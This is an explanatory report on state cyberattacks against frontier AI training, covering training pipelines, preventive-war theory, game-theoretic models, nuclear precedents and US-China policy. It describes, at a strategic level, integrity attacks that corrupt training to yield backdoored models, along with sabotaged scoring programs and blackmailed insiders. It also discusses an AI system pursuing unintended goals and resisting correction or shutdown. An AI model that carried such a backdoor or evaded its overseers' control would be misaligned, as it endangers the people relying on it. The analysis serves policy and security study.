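# State cyberattacks on AI training: motives, capabilities and near-future scenarios

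## What is AI training, and what would it mean for a state to attack it?

A state cyberattack on AI training is a government's attempt to use computer networks to disrupt, damage or corrupt the process of building an advanced AI model in another country. The possible targets are the few frontier developers, which are the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time. Most of today's frontier developers are American or Chinese companies.

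*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of a data company, is a much-discussed statement of why a government might attack AI training. It argues that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage would hold everyone back. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument relies on the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project, and whether sabotage is that easy depends a good deal on what such a project consists of.

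### From data to weights

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run uses data to adjust these parameters over weeks or months of computation. The final values are called the model's weights.

Developers first collect text, computer code, images and other material, remove duplicates and junk, and convert the rest into numerical form. Some of the material is synthetic, meaning that other AI models generated it. This work begins long before the training run, and nobody can read more than a tiny part of the resulting dataset.

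Engineers also write the code that defines the model's structure, feeds it data and divides the work among machines, but training software usually relies on many packages from outside suppliers and volunteers too. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, late 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is trying to replace such packages with its own.

The computation itself takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working in step. At each step the chips take different portions of the data, run the model on them and measure how wrong its predictions are. From the errors they compute a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the direction and amount by which a small change in that parameter would alter the error. The chips then pool their gradients into an average $g_t$ and update every parameter:

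$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction. Real systems refine this rule, but two of its features matter for sabotage. The chips have to exchange results before they can go on, so a fault in one machine can leave thousands of others idle. Each step also starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so an unnoticed error can carry into every later step, though training averages away a lot of small random noise.

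The chips depend on a good deal of ordinary infrastructure. Storage systems hold the data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state that let work resume after a failure. The largest sites draw hundreds of megawatts, about what a city uses, and cooling plants must remove the heat that nearly all of this power becomes. The developer often does not own the building. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing hardware in 2024 and rented it from cloud companies, while SpaceX now rents part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. An attack on one site could therefore hit the owner and several tenants at once, including some with whom the attacker has no dispute.

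Training also depends on researchers, who watch the error figures during a run, decide whether an odd reading matters, and change settings or go back to an earlier checkpoint when it does. Much of their judgement rests on experience that nobody has written down. They are also a point of weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues include blackmailed insiders among the means of sabotage.

This first long phase, called pre-training, produces a model that predicts text well but does not yet do useful work reliably. Later phases change that, and reinforcement learning has become the most important of them. Developers give the model tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, let many copies attempt them, score the attempts automatically, and shift the weights towards whatever scored well. This phase has parts that pre-training lacks, including the simulated settings in which the model works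 and the programs that score it. If a scoring program is wrong, the model learns the wrong behaviour, whether the error is accidental or an attacker caused it. A training "run" is therefore a series of stages, and a saboteur who fails to compromise one may be able to compromise another.

At the end of training, the developer has a set of files containing the model's weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer drive. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) puts the research investment behind today's weights in the billions of dollars. Most discussion of security at AI companies has been about theft because weights cost far more to produce than to copy.

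Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and estimated that final training runs took a minority of the research computing budget at all three. At OpenAI in 2024, the rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The estimates are rough. For OpenAI, they combine press reports of total spending with Epoch AI's guesses at what each released model cost to train, and they count as "final" only the run that produced the released version. But the pattern held across companies of very different sizes in two countries. It matters to an attacker because ruining one final run leaves the developer with most of what it learned from its experiments. The experiments are also a target, and slowing the research programme may hurt the developer more than losing a month at the end.

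The size of a training run is also an unreliable guide to its importance. OpenAI used around 100 times more training computation for each new generation of its GPT models, but GPT-5, released in 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI expected growth to return to trend. It also noted that data centre construction had continued in the meantime, leaving developers with more computing power relative to the size of a run. An outsider who can see the data centres cannot easily tell which of the jobs inside them will produce the next leading model.

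### Spying, prepositioning, stopping and corrupting

A government that gains access to a developer's computers can do four rather different things with it.

A state can use cyber espionage, which means secretly accessing computers to copy information. It could copy research results, staff messages, plans or the model's weights while the training run continues undisturbed.

A state can also preposition, which means gaining and keeping covert access so that it can disrupt the system later. This doesn't affect the training run at this stage either, which causes trouble for both sides. An intruder who came to read files may have exactly the same access as one waiting for an order to cause damage, so a developer that discovers an intruder has to guess at the purpose.

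A state can stop the training, for instance by disabling machines or interrupting their power and cooling. The developer knows at once that something is wrong, but not necessarily that someone caused it. The developer mainly loses time, and how much depends on what has to be repaired and how much of the run survives in checkpoints.

A state could also mount an integrity attack, which leaves a system running but makes its results wrong. Such an attack on training could produce a model that is worse than it should have been, or one that behaves normally except in circumstances the attacker chose. A worse model would waste the entire run, as well as the time spent working out why it performed poorly. A model that misbehaves only in chosen circumstances could do harm long after training, once people rely on it. Integrity attacks are also much harder to carry out, because the attacker has to understand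 the run well enough to change its outcome without making the change obvious.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange such actions on an escalation ladder that rises from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical strikes, and wider hostilities. Covert sabotage corresponds roughly to corrupting the result, and open cyberattacks to stopping the work. The ladder has no rung for prepositioning, which is odd because a state that wants to be able to sabotage at short notice would probably have to preposition first. It also puts the theft of weights on the same rung as covert sabotage. The two may anger the victim about equally, but they affect the balance between two rivals differently.

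Stealing another state's AI technology can speed up the thief's own work, but it leaves the victim's capability intact. Sabotaging AI training slows the victim down, and the attacker gains only to the extent that it benefits from that setback. A state that wants a capability therefore has a reason to steal it, while one that fears a capability in someone else's hands has a reason to destroy it. Stealing a copy may not ease that fear at all, because the other side still has the capability.

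### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Strategists distinguish pre-emptive attacks from preventive ones. A pre-emptive attack hits a rival who is about to strike, as when a man sees a fist drawn back and punches first. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a shopkeeper burns down a competitor's half-built store because it would take his customers next year. Unlike the man who saw the fist, the shopkeeper is acting only on a forecast, and his competitor has not done anything to him yet.

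The difference affects how other governments judge an attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may act first against an imminent armed attack, but far fewer defend using force against a danger that might emerge years later. The difference also affects how sound the decision is, because a forecast of a more distant danger can be wrong in more ways.

An attack on a training run would nearly always be preventive, because a half-trained model threatens nobody. A rival fears the finished model and what its owner may do with it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the early nuclear age, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and when the United States in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Elsewhere they call attacks on AI projects "preemptive", a term usually reserved for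 strikes against an imminent attack. This loose usage may arise partly because the distinction is hard to draw for AI. A government that believed a model would give its owner an overwhelming advantage within days of completion might see the last week of training as an imminent attack. That belief would still be a forecast about what the model can do, which developers themselves often do not know until they have tested it.

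### What the public record contains

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging a frontier training run. Public accusations against states and companies concern spying and copying. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Such copying does not stop or spoil the training of the copied model.

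Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society through interviews, a workshop and a separate rating exercise. The AI experts among them consistently said that states were actively targeting US AI capabilities. Participants ranked a national strategy to deter "theft or sabotage" of AI assets as the most important priority. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the ranking does not show how many participants worried about sabotage in particular, and because several of the team work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers. The researchers disclose this, and RAND, the research institute that reviewed the work, asked its reviewers to check for bias.

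How much should the lack of a confirmed case reassure anyone? That turns on how likely the public would have been to hear of one. Let $p$ be an analyst's initial belief that some state has already corrupted a frontier run, and $d$ the chance that such an attack, if it had happened, would by now be public. After silence, the belief should be

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If $p$ is 10 per cent, silence cuts the belief to about 1 per cent when $d$ is 90 per cent, but only to about 9 per cent when $d$ is 10 per cent. These inputs are invented, but there are reasons to think that $d$ is closer to 10 per cent for covert corruption.

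Training runs can go wrong without any attack, and even a run with no faults can produce a disappointing model. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that outcomes are hard to predict "even without bugs", which makes sabotage harder to recognise. A developer whose new model falls short will first check its data, its settings and its own mistakes, which is usually the right place to start.

Disclosure is another. In December 2026, press reports said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems, and that it limits what it publishes about its security controls to avoid helping attackers (*China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The policy is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with little information about those controls. Gekker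 and colleagues put trusted channels for sharing incidents among developers and governments second in their ranking, and describe defenders as often working in isolation. Governments that learn of an intrusion through their own spying have another reason to stay silent, because an accusation can expose the source.

The public depends on a developer's word to know why a training run is late, as a recent case shows. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), published by the news site Axios, describes an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, released on 30 November 2026. Pre-training of the company's next model had slipped from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei attributed the delay to stricter safety and security standards, and said that it was not due to an incident or to any credible concern that one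 had occurred, according to Mathur. There is no public reason to doubt him, but a successful attack could also delay training by a few weeks, and nobody outside the company could have told from the length of the delay which had caused it. Amodei added that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number he considered typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. That number does not show whether anyone had exploited the issues.

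The lack of public reports is still some evidence that these attacks haven't happened. It is stronger evidence against attacks that stop work outright, because an outage at a large site involves utilities, landlords and other tenants, and some of them would probably talk. The US government has also accused Chinese companies by name of copying, and firm proof of sabotage would give it a stronger grievance and at least some reason to publish. Frequent, open disruption of frontier training is therefore unlikely to have gone unnoticed, though a rare and subtle corruption could have.

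Past cases are little help in judging how likely an attack is, so the judgment has to rest mostly on whether a government has the motive and the capacity. To have a motive, it must believe that a rival's training run threatens it, and that interfering is better than copying the result, catching up or doing nothing. To have the capacity, it must be able to enter the developer's network and then do enough damage, to the right work, for the delay or the spoiled model to change what the rival can do. A weak state may have good reason to fear a run that it cannot disrupt, and a state with excellent hackers may be so far ahead that it has little to gain. An attack is likely only if one government has both motive and capacity during the months the run lasts.

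## Why would a government want to stop a rival's AI training?

A state that sabotages a rival's training run gains only by preventing what the rival could have done with the finished model. Political scientists have long studied this reasoning in their work on preventive war, and much of the writing on attacks against AI projects borrows from that work.

### A promise that nothing enforces

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer a settlement that gives them the same result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that a state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The other state foresees this and may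 choose to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Scholars call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war even between governments that know each other's strength perfectly.

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large and rapid shift in power can make every possible bargain fail. In a simplified version of his argument, two states divide a stake worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability $p$, and victory would give it the whole stake in both periods. If it waits, its chance of winning falls by $\Delta$. Fighting in either period reduces its payoff by $c$.

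Fighting today is therefore worth $2p - c$. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can offer today is the entire stake, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rival will concede only what the weakened state could then win by force, which is $p - \Delta - c$. No offer can prevent war when

$$2p - c > 1 + (p - \Delta - c), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \Delta > 1 - p$$

A state with a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today would fight rather than let that chance fall below 40 per cent. If it expected the chance to fall only to 60 per cent, its rival could prevent the war by offering concessions.

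A government that expects a rival's next model to overturn the military balance is like the state facing the steep fall. It has until the rival finishes the model to act, or perhaps until the rival puts it to use. The comparison with war is imperfect, because victory in the example settles both periods for good, while wrecking a training run only postpones the shift. The attacker may face the same choice again a few months later.

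Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the commitment problem to AI. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Any penalty for breaking a promise of restraint would have to exceed the gain from breaking it, and that gain might be enormous. A financial penalty that looks huge today might also seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. They call this the power shift problem. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a state's intentions change. A president who sincerely renounces domination can lose office, or can change their mind once domination is within reach.

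The fact that American developers are private companies may not reassure Beijing much. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers discussing AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. Washington could have the same worry about Chinese companies, and a promise from Beijing would be no easier to enforce than one from Washington.

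### Fear that the rival will lose control

A government may also fear that a rival's project will go wrong. A very capable AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend, and they might be unable to correct it or shut it down. The damage could spread to other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this fear as a second ground for sabotage, alongside the fear that the project will succeed.

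A promise of restraint would not reassure a government that fears a rival will lose control of its AI, because this fear doesn't depend on the rival's intentions. Even an ally could share it. Stealing the model or building a better one first would not make the rival's system safer either. Bargaining is somewhat more likely to work here than against the fear of domination, because an uncontrolled system could also harm the state that built it.

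It is doubtful that sabotage would reduce this danger. A delay helps if the developer spends it on safety work, but the developer could equally spend it repairing machines and then cut testing short to catch up. Corrupting the run with an integrity attack might even produce the sort of unpredictable model the attacker feared. A government with this motive therefore has more reason to stop a run than to corrupt it, and even more reason to talk to the developer's government first.

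### When an attack would pay

A simple test brings these considerations together. Compared with doing nothing, an attack pays when

$$s \times r \times q \times L > C$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead if nobody interferes, and $L$ is the loss that would follow. $s$ is the chance that the attack works, and $r$ is the share of the danger that the resulting delay removes. $C$ is the attacker's expected loss from attacking, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war.

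Suppose, purely for illustration, that $q = 0.2$ and $L = 100$, so the expected loss is 20, and that $s = 0.5$ and $C = 3$. If the delay removes a tenth of the danger, the left side is 1 and the attack is a mistake. If it removes half, the left side is 5 and the attack is worthwhile. The break-even point is $r = 0.3$.

A government with excellent hackers and a fear of its rival may still have no good reason to attack if delaying the rival's training would change little. A two-month delay would put a government that trails by six weeks slightly ahead, but one that trails by six months would still be four months behind, which may be no safer. The number of rival developers matters too. The United States has several companies close to the frontier, and stopping one of them does little about the others. A third country without a frontier developer of its own would gain least, since delaying the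 leader might hand the lead to somebody else.

The value of $q$ depends on beliefs that a government can't hold with much confidence. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. A government that assigns a 50% probability to the first, and 50% to the second if the first is true, gets $q = 0.25$. Doubt about the third reduces the expected loss $L$, as does a belief that the advantage would be temporary.

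The fear of losing control of an AI adds a second term to the left side. If an accident has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 200, the expected loss is 10. If a successful attack halved this danger, the term would be $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 2.5$. That would raise the failing case above from 1 to 3.5, just enough to justify the attack. But if sabotage led the developer to skip tests and so increased the danger by a fifth, the term would be $-1$, which would cancel the whole benefit. Whether the attack looks justified can therefore depend on a guess about how the rival's engineers would respond to sabotage.

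An attack must also be worth more than the alternatives. In the case where attacking is worthwhile, its net value is $5 - 3 = 2$. If stealing the model would remove 15 per cent of the danger, with drawbacks valued at 0.5, theft would be worth $0.15 \times 20 - 0.5 = 2.5$, and a sensible government would steal the model instead. Theft can be the better option without removing much of the danger, because it usually takes fewer resources and is less provocative.

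Instead of attacking a rival's AI training, a government could speed up its own AI development. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a normal pace of development and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of coming first exceeds the perceived risk of haste, and cooperation is more stable when it does not. The model does not include sabotage, and the country that comes second still benefits because it can adopt the technology after the winner has built it. A government that expects to benefit from second place has little reason to attack the leader. To have a motive for sabotage, it would have to believe that coming second would be a disaster.

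A state can also bargain with its rival or prepare for the rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled forces an adversary acquires. Such preparation lowers $L$ in the test without provoking anyone, whichever side finishes first.

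### RAND's framework for preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the fullest treatment of the question from the study of war. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Burdette and Demelash define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in his newsletter and discusses what they mean for AI policy (*Import AI 430*, 2025).

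The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size, speed and duration. If a technology makes a rival somewhat richer over twenty years, the other side has time to adapt, copy it or find allies, but not if the same gain comes within one year with no prospect of catching up. This variable determines $q$ and much of $L$, as defined above.

A second variable is how well the available preventive strategies would work. If progress depends on a few large data centres, an attacker has few targets. RAND advises potential victims to build "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that no single loss is critical, which lowers both $s$ and $r$.

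The third variable is the harm those strategies could do to the state that uses them. For nuclear powers, the greatest danger is escalation to general war, which could bring about the ruin the attack was meant to prevent. Before using force, leaders would have to believe they could keep the conflict contained.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, whether that means armed conflict or excessive demands from a rival that has grown strong enough to make them. This helps explain why American progress in AI alarms some governments far more than others. Britain and France have also fallen behind American developers, but there is no sign that either sees this as a reason for sabotage.

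RAND found that an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Even so, the probability of war is low in absolute terms in both versions of the study. A state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

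That last result implies that the United States would have more reason to attack a Chinese project shortly after an American success than China would have to attack the American project beforehand, even though the state about to be left behind would appear to have more to fear. The same would hold with the countries reversed. Part of the explanation may be that a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have better tools for attack and better protection against reprisals.

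These findings come from reasoning about three scenarios, and there are no past AGI races to check them against. They are also mainly about war. Covert sabotage could be more likely than war, because a government might choose it in the hope of avoiding one.

### Sabotage as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, reaches a more pessimistic result. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the model, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

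Invented payoffs show how this comes about. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second the Chinese.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. Sabotage is therefore better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back.

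Root then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate. With the payoffs above, suppose that another round follows with probability $w$ and that one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good. Holding back is then worth $3/(1-w)$, while sabotaging is worth $4 + w/(1-w)$, so cooperation can last if $w$ is at least one third. Cooperation may be harder with AGI because one side's breakthrough could end the game, leaving no later round in which to punish a defector. Covert sabotage also weakens the threat of punishment, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

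In a final version, Root includes dangers that both countries share and build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and AI systems that don't act as their makers want. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation, as the second motive would suggest.

How much weight to give the sabotage equilibrium depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. In the table, sabotaging a rival that holds back brings a net gain. Subtracting 2 from each saboteur's payoff, for the cost of the operation and the expected reprisals, makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. Sabotage then yields 2, compared with 3 for holding back, if the rival holds back, and −1, compared with 0, if the rival sabotages. The game shows how two governments could end up sabotaging each other even though neither wants that outcome. Whether they are in such a game depends on how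 well sabotage works, how much it costs and what reprisals it brings.

### What states did about nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical comparison. They could suddenly change the balance of power, and several governments had to decide whether to attack a rival's programme before it produced a bomb. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear programme. It found that states were more likely to do either when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the country developing the weapon was highly autocratic.

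This fits the fourth RAND variable well, because a shift in power alarms governments chiefly when they already see the other side as an enemy. The United States and China have diverging interests and fought each other in Korea, but only China has the kind of government that made a nuclear programme a more likely target. On this evidence alone, Washington would be somewhat more inclined to consider attacking a Chinese project than Beijing would be to consider attacking an American one.

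Most of the strikes up to 2000 took place during wars already under way. Allied commandos and bombers hit the heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Because the attackers were already at war, they did not face the main risk of a peacetime strike, which is starting a war.

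The best-known exception is Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel had a single visible target, which it destroyed before the reactor began operating, and Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to retaliate seriously. At the time, $s$ was high and $C$ looked bearable, but the value of $r$ is still in dispute. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route to the bomb, but also prompted Iraq's leaders to start a determined secret weapons programme.

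Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges without any bombing.

Governments have held back in cases that seemed at least as threatening. The Johnson administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964, but found no Soviet interest in joint action and decided it would rather see a Chinese test than start an unprovoked war. China exploded its first bomb that October. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during the border conflict of 1969, but refrained. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared options against North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but it expected a war with very heavy casualties in South Korea and instead made a deal that froze the reactor for some years. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. India repeatedly considered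 attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, which would have put its own reactors at some risk. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

In these cases fear was enough to make governments consider an attack, but the risks and the hope of a bargain often kept them from carrying it out. Every country whose weapons programme was bombed lacked nuclear weapons at the time. The United States and China both have them, so their rivalry looks more like the cases in which governments held back from an open attack. A covert cyber operation carries less risk, so the record of bombing raids is a weaker guide to whether a government would attempt one.

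The comparison also fails because the targets differ. A nuclear programme needs a reactor or an enrichment plant to make bomb material, and losing one can set it back years. A working bomb is also a fairly clear threshold, since a country either has one or does not. It is much less obvious that AI has any equivalent.

### Would there be a moment to forestall?

Sceptics doubt that AI will shift power as the preventive argument requires, partly because powerful technologies take time to spread through an economy and an army. Training a better model does not immediately produce new weapons, trained officers or factories. If progress stays gradual, the RAND analysis that Clark describes implies less danger of attack, because states that are behind can expect to catch up before their position becomes hopeless. In the two-period example, $\Delta$ would be small in any one period and a bargain would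 remain possible throughout.

It is also unclear which training run an attacker should stop. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that people tend to reserve the term AI for whatever computers cannot yet do. Machines that could beat the best players at chess or Go were once expected to count as intelligent, but people saw them as ordinary programs once they existed. People may keep redefining AGI in the same way. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds no discrete threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI), its term for still more capable systems, either. Reaching ASI a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capabilities.

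The strongest objection to the idea that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage is that rivals may have nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not give its owner a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or a perfect defence against them. Either task would be extremely complex, and no state could test its plan under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks, or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with a vast economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, $L$ is far smaller for China, the United States or Russia than talk of domination suggests, though a state without nuclear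 weapons has less reason to feel reassured.

The main reply is that AI might speed up its own development. If AI systems took over AI research, a small lead could grow into a large one faster than a rival could respond. IAPS gives such an "intelligence explosion" as a reason to expect that China would fear losing nearly all its power if the United States alone had ASI. An intelligence explosion could also provide the moment that sceptics say is missing. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Hendrycks's example of a line that rivals might refuse to let each other cross: thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects this stage to last months and to be visible enough to sabotage.

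Such a process would certainly leave less time to act. But outsiders might not recognise it in time, since AI systems may take over research piece by piece inside companies that already use them heavily. Fearon's point about nuclear forces would also still hold unless the faster research produced something that could defeat those forces before the other side noticed and adapted.

A government can still act on a belief that the sceptics have refuted. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think the technology will do. Fear that a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming first strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. He is writing about how armed forces adopt AI, but a government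 that overrated a rival's AI in the same way would overestimate both $q$ and $L$.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* provides a little evidence of how American participants might reason under these conditions. It describes exercises set in a scenario where US intelligence reported a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants put much of their effort into how the government could find out what was really happening in both countries. Those who saw a large advantage in being first favoured a more aggressive response. Participants faced no real consequences, so the exercises are better evidence of how beliefs shape preferences than of what a president would order.

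According to Clark, government advisers who explain to leaders how powerful AI might become could make a preventive attack more likely, but saying little would leave leaders unprepared if the predictions came true. He notes that most people would immediately say leaders ought to know, but he does not think that settles the matter.

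## Do governments today try to stop rival AI training or to copy its results?

Officials in Washington and Beijing describe each other's AI as a danger, but neither government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's training runs. The publicly visible actions are milder, with the United States restricting what China can buy and Chinese companies, according to American accounts, copying what they can access.

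### How Beijing sees American AI

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published an article on the risks of AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named two American models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He called them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities and warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

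Chen worries about what finished models can do in someone else's hands, and copying the models would not ease that worry. But Martin reports no threat against American training. Chen complained about foreign export controls and closed models, and he called AI an "international public good". His list of six risks put political stability first and did not include an American bid for AGI. The other five were cyberattacks, espionage, American technology controls, government decisions made by algorithm, and AI in warfare.

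A day after the article came out, China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, which treats "loss of control" as a core risk. Chinese officials therefore take seriously the fear that an AI will escape its makers' control, which is the second motive for sabotage. But the framework is guidance, and it deals more with how China wants AI built than with what China might do to a foreign developer.

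A government that expects AGI to decide the balance of power has a much stronger motive to attack than one that expects AI to work like electricity, with the gains going to whoever uses it most widely. China's published plans lean towards the second view. The "AI Plus" plan, which its cabinet issued in August 2025, sets no date for AGI but aims for the use of AI devices and agents by people and firms to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

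*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers four competing interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the reality is a messy mix of all four. It says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is "not the North Star" for China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, American progress could take China by surprise and leave it no time to interfere.

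These beliefs could change quickly. In the IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI's effects become more visible. This is one analyst's judgement, but Chen's article suggests that the change might start with hacking, where officials can already see what the models do.

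### How Washington tries to slow China

American officials speak more openly about a race. In September 2026 Nick Andersen, the acting director of the cyber defence agency CISA, urged AI companies to stop Chinese copying that could "close the gap" with American developers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). That same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A government that shares Andersen's worry has a reason to slow China down, but it would have little need to if it believed Bessent.

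The United States tries to slow China mainly through export controls. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them, and it has since both tightened and loosened the rules. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, explained the reasoning a few weeks before the first rules. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

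Export controls and sabotage have the same broad aim of making a rival's training slower or smaller, but a control is public, the government can lift it in exchange for something, and it doesn't damage anything the rival already has. The expected loss $C$ in the earlier test is fairly low, because the rival would probably respond with a trade measure rather than a counter-attack. The share of the danger removed, $r$, is hard to estimate, since China also makes its own chips and its engineers learn to do more with fewer of them. Washington has less need of riskier measures as long as it thinks the controls are working.

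The United States has also restricted the models themselves. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department strictly limited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, fearing that China and other countries would use them against American interests. Anthropic switched off public access to both models worldwide while it sought clarification. By September the company was again describing Fable as generally accessible.

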